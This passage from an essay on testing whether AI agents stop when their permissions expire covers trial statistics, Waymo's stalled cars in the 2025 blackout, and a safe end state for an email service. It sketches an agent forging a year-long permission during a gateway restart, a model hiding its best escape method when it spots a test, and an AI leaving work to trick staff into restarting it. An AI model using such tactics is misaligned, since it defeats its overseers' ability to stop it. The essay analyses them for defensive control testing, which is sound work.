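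The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, though. Most of the 15,000 might be routine replies, but a single one could delete the customer database. No practical interval is short enough to prevent that, so agents should either need separate approval for each of the most dangerous actions or be unable to take them at all.

### What 300 successful stops show

One successful run could be luck, so suppose the team stops the service 300 times without a failure. The same 3/n limit that applied to Google DeepMind's shutdown trials puts the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 1%, a company that relied on the stop ten times would have almost a 10% chance of at least one failure.

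A run that stops 1,000 copies counts as one trial, not 1,000. The copies share a gateway, a clock and an issuer, so a flaw in any of these could keep them all running. A run should count as a failure if even one copy keeps going. If each copy independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of running past the cutoff, at least one of the 1,000 would do so in about 1% of runs.

The 1% limit also holds only if a real emergency resembles a random draw from the same kinds of trials, which may not be true if the system can choose its moment. Suppose the gateway restarts once a week and, for a few seconds afterwards, accepts permissions without checking their signatures. An agent that noticed this could write itself a permission lasting a year. Each test covers the minute in which the permissions expire, and a week has 10,080 minutes, so 300 tests at random times would have about a 3% chance of including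 a restart, but an agent that runs for a week can wait for one. The team would report a failure rate below 1%, even though the stop would fail every time against an agent that had used the restart.

More random trials are an inefficient way to find such a flaw. The team should withhold renewals at the worst times it can think of, such as during restarts, software updates, clock changes and heavy traffic. Planchon and colleagues similarly assumed in their analysis that a further accident would strike at the worst point in each EBR-II test. Attackers should also have weeks to study the gateway, since finding one flaw would be more useful than another hundred passes.

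A model that recognised the test might hold back its best escape method, so the team can't rely on attacks by agents alone. But the gateway can be a short program with fixed rules, which is much easier to analyse than a language model. Engineers can read all of it and may be able to prove that it never accepts an expired permission, provided that the clock and the computer it runs on work correctly.

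### Waymo's stalled cars

A system can stop as designed and still do harm. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

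Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, though Waymo says some were due to ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

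A small number of cars caused serious problems. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Other drivers can usually go around one car that waits a few minutes for advice, but many cars waiting at once can overwhelm the remote workers and block the streets. A test with three cars would probably have missed this problem, which is another reason to enlarge the agent test to its full 1,000 copies.

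Engineers who design driverless cars call the state a car should reach when it can't finish its trip a "minimal risk condition." Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. Smith thinks a car that pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't has not reached a minimal risk condition. Smith also noticed that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking others, so crews might have had to free them in a particular order.

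A system's condition can also get worse after it stops. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

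After the blackout, Waymo made its cars less dependent on outside help. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so a car at a traffic light without power doesn't need to ask what to do, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This makes sense for a car, because stopping in traffic is dangerous. But the gateway has to prevent an agent that may be out of control from continuing without permission, so the agents need a way to stop that doesn't leave customers stranded.

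### A safe end state for the email service

The company should define the safe end state before the test. For this service, it might require that:

- no program started by an agent is still running or waiting to start;
- every account update is either complete or undone;
- every customer with an urgent problem can reach a person;
- all of this remains true for three days without any repairs by the test team.

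An ordinary database can group account updates into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If a permission expires halfway through, the database discards the changes. Emails can't be undone once sent, so the agents' messages would go into a queue, and a separate program would release each set of instructions only when the set was complete.

Urgent requests are harder to handle. If a typical customer needs 60 actions, the agents serve 500 customers a minute at full speed, or 30,000 an hour. If one in 100 has an urgent problem, 300 an hour would need a person after the stop. An employee who spends ten minutes on each could help six an hour, so the company would need 50 people ready to take over. With five, it would soon have a backlog like Waymo's. Any comparison between this service and one without an expiring permission should include the cost of those employees.

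The end state also has to last until someone makes a sound decision to restart. Conitzer points out that an AI could leave behind work designed to trick people into turning it back on. Staff should therefore base the decision on records the agents don't control, not on the agents' own explanations.

### What a pass would establish

If the full-scale test succeeded, the company would have good evidence that:

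- all 1,000 copies stop within 60 seconds of their last renewal, without a stop command or an automatic monitor;
- the copies with instructions to resist couldn't get past the gateway in the time they had;
- the team understands the service well enough to predict how much the agents will do before they stop;
- the service reaches its safe end state and stays there for at least three days.

It would not have established that:

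- a more capable agent, or one with months to look for a flaw, would also stop;
- the actions that agents can still take before their permissions expire are harmless;
- a copy of the model running outside the gateway would stop;
- staff would withhold renewals in a real emergency, since in the test they switched off the issuer according to a plan.

Engineers use the term "test envelope" for the range of conditions that a test and its supporting analysis cover. A new model, a change to the gateway or a move from 1,000 copies to 10,000 could take the service outside that range. The team would then have to repeat at least the small runs, and repeat the full-scale test if the results no longer matched the predictions.
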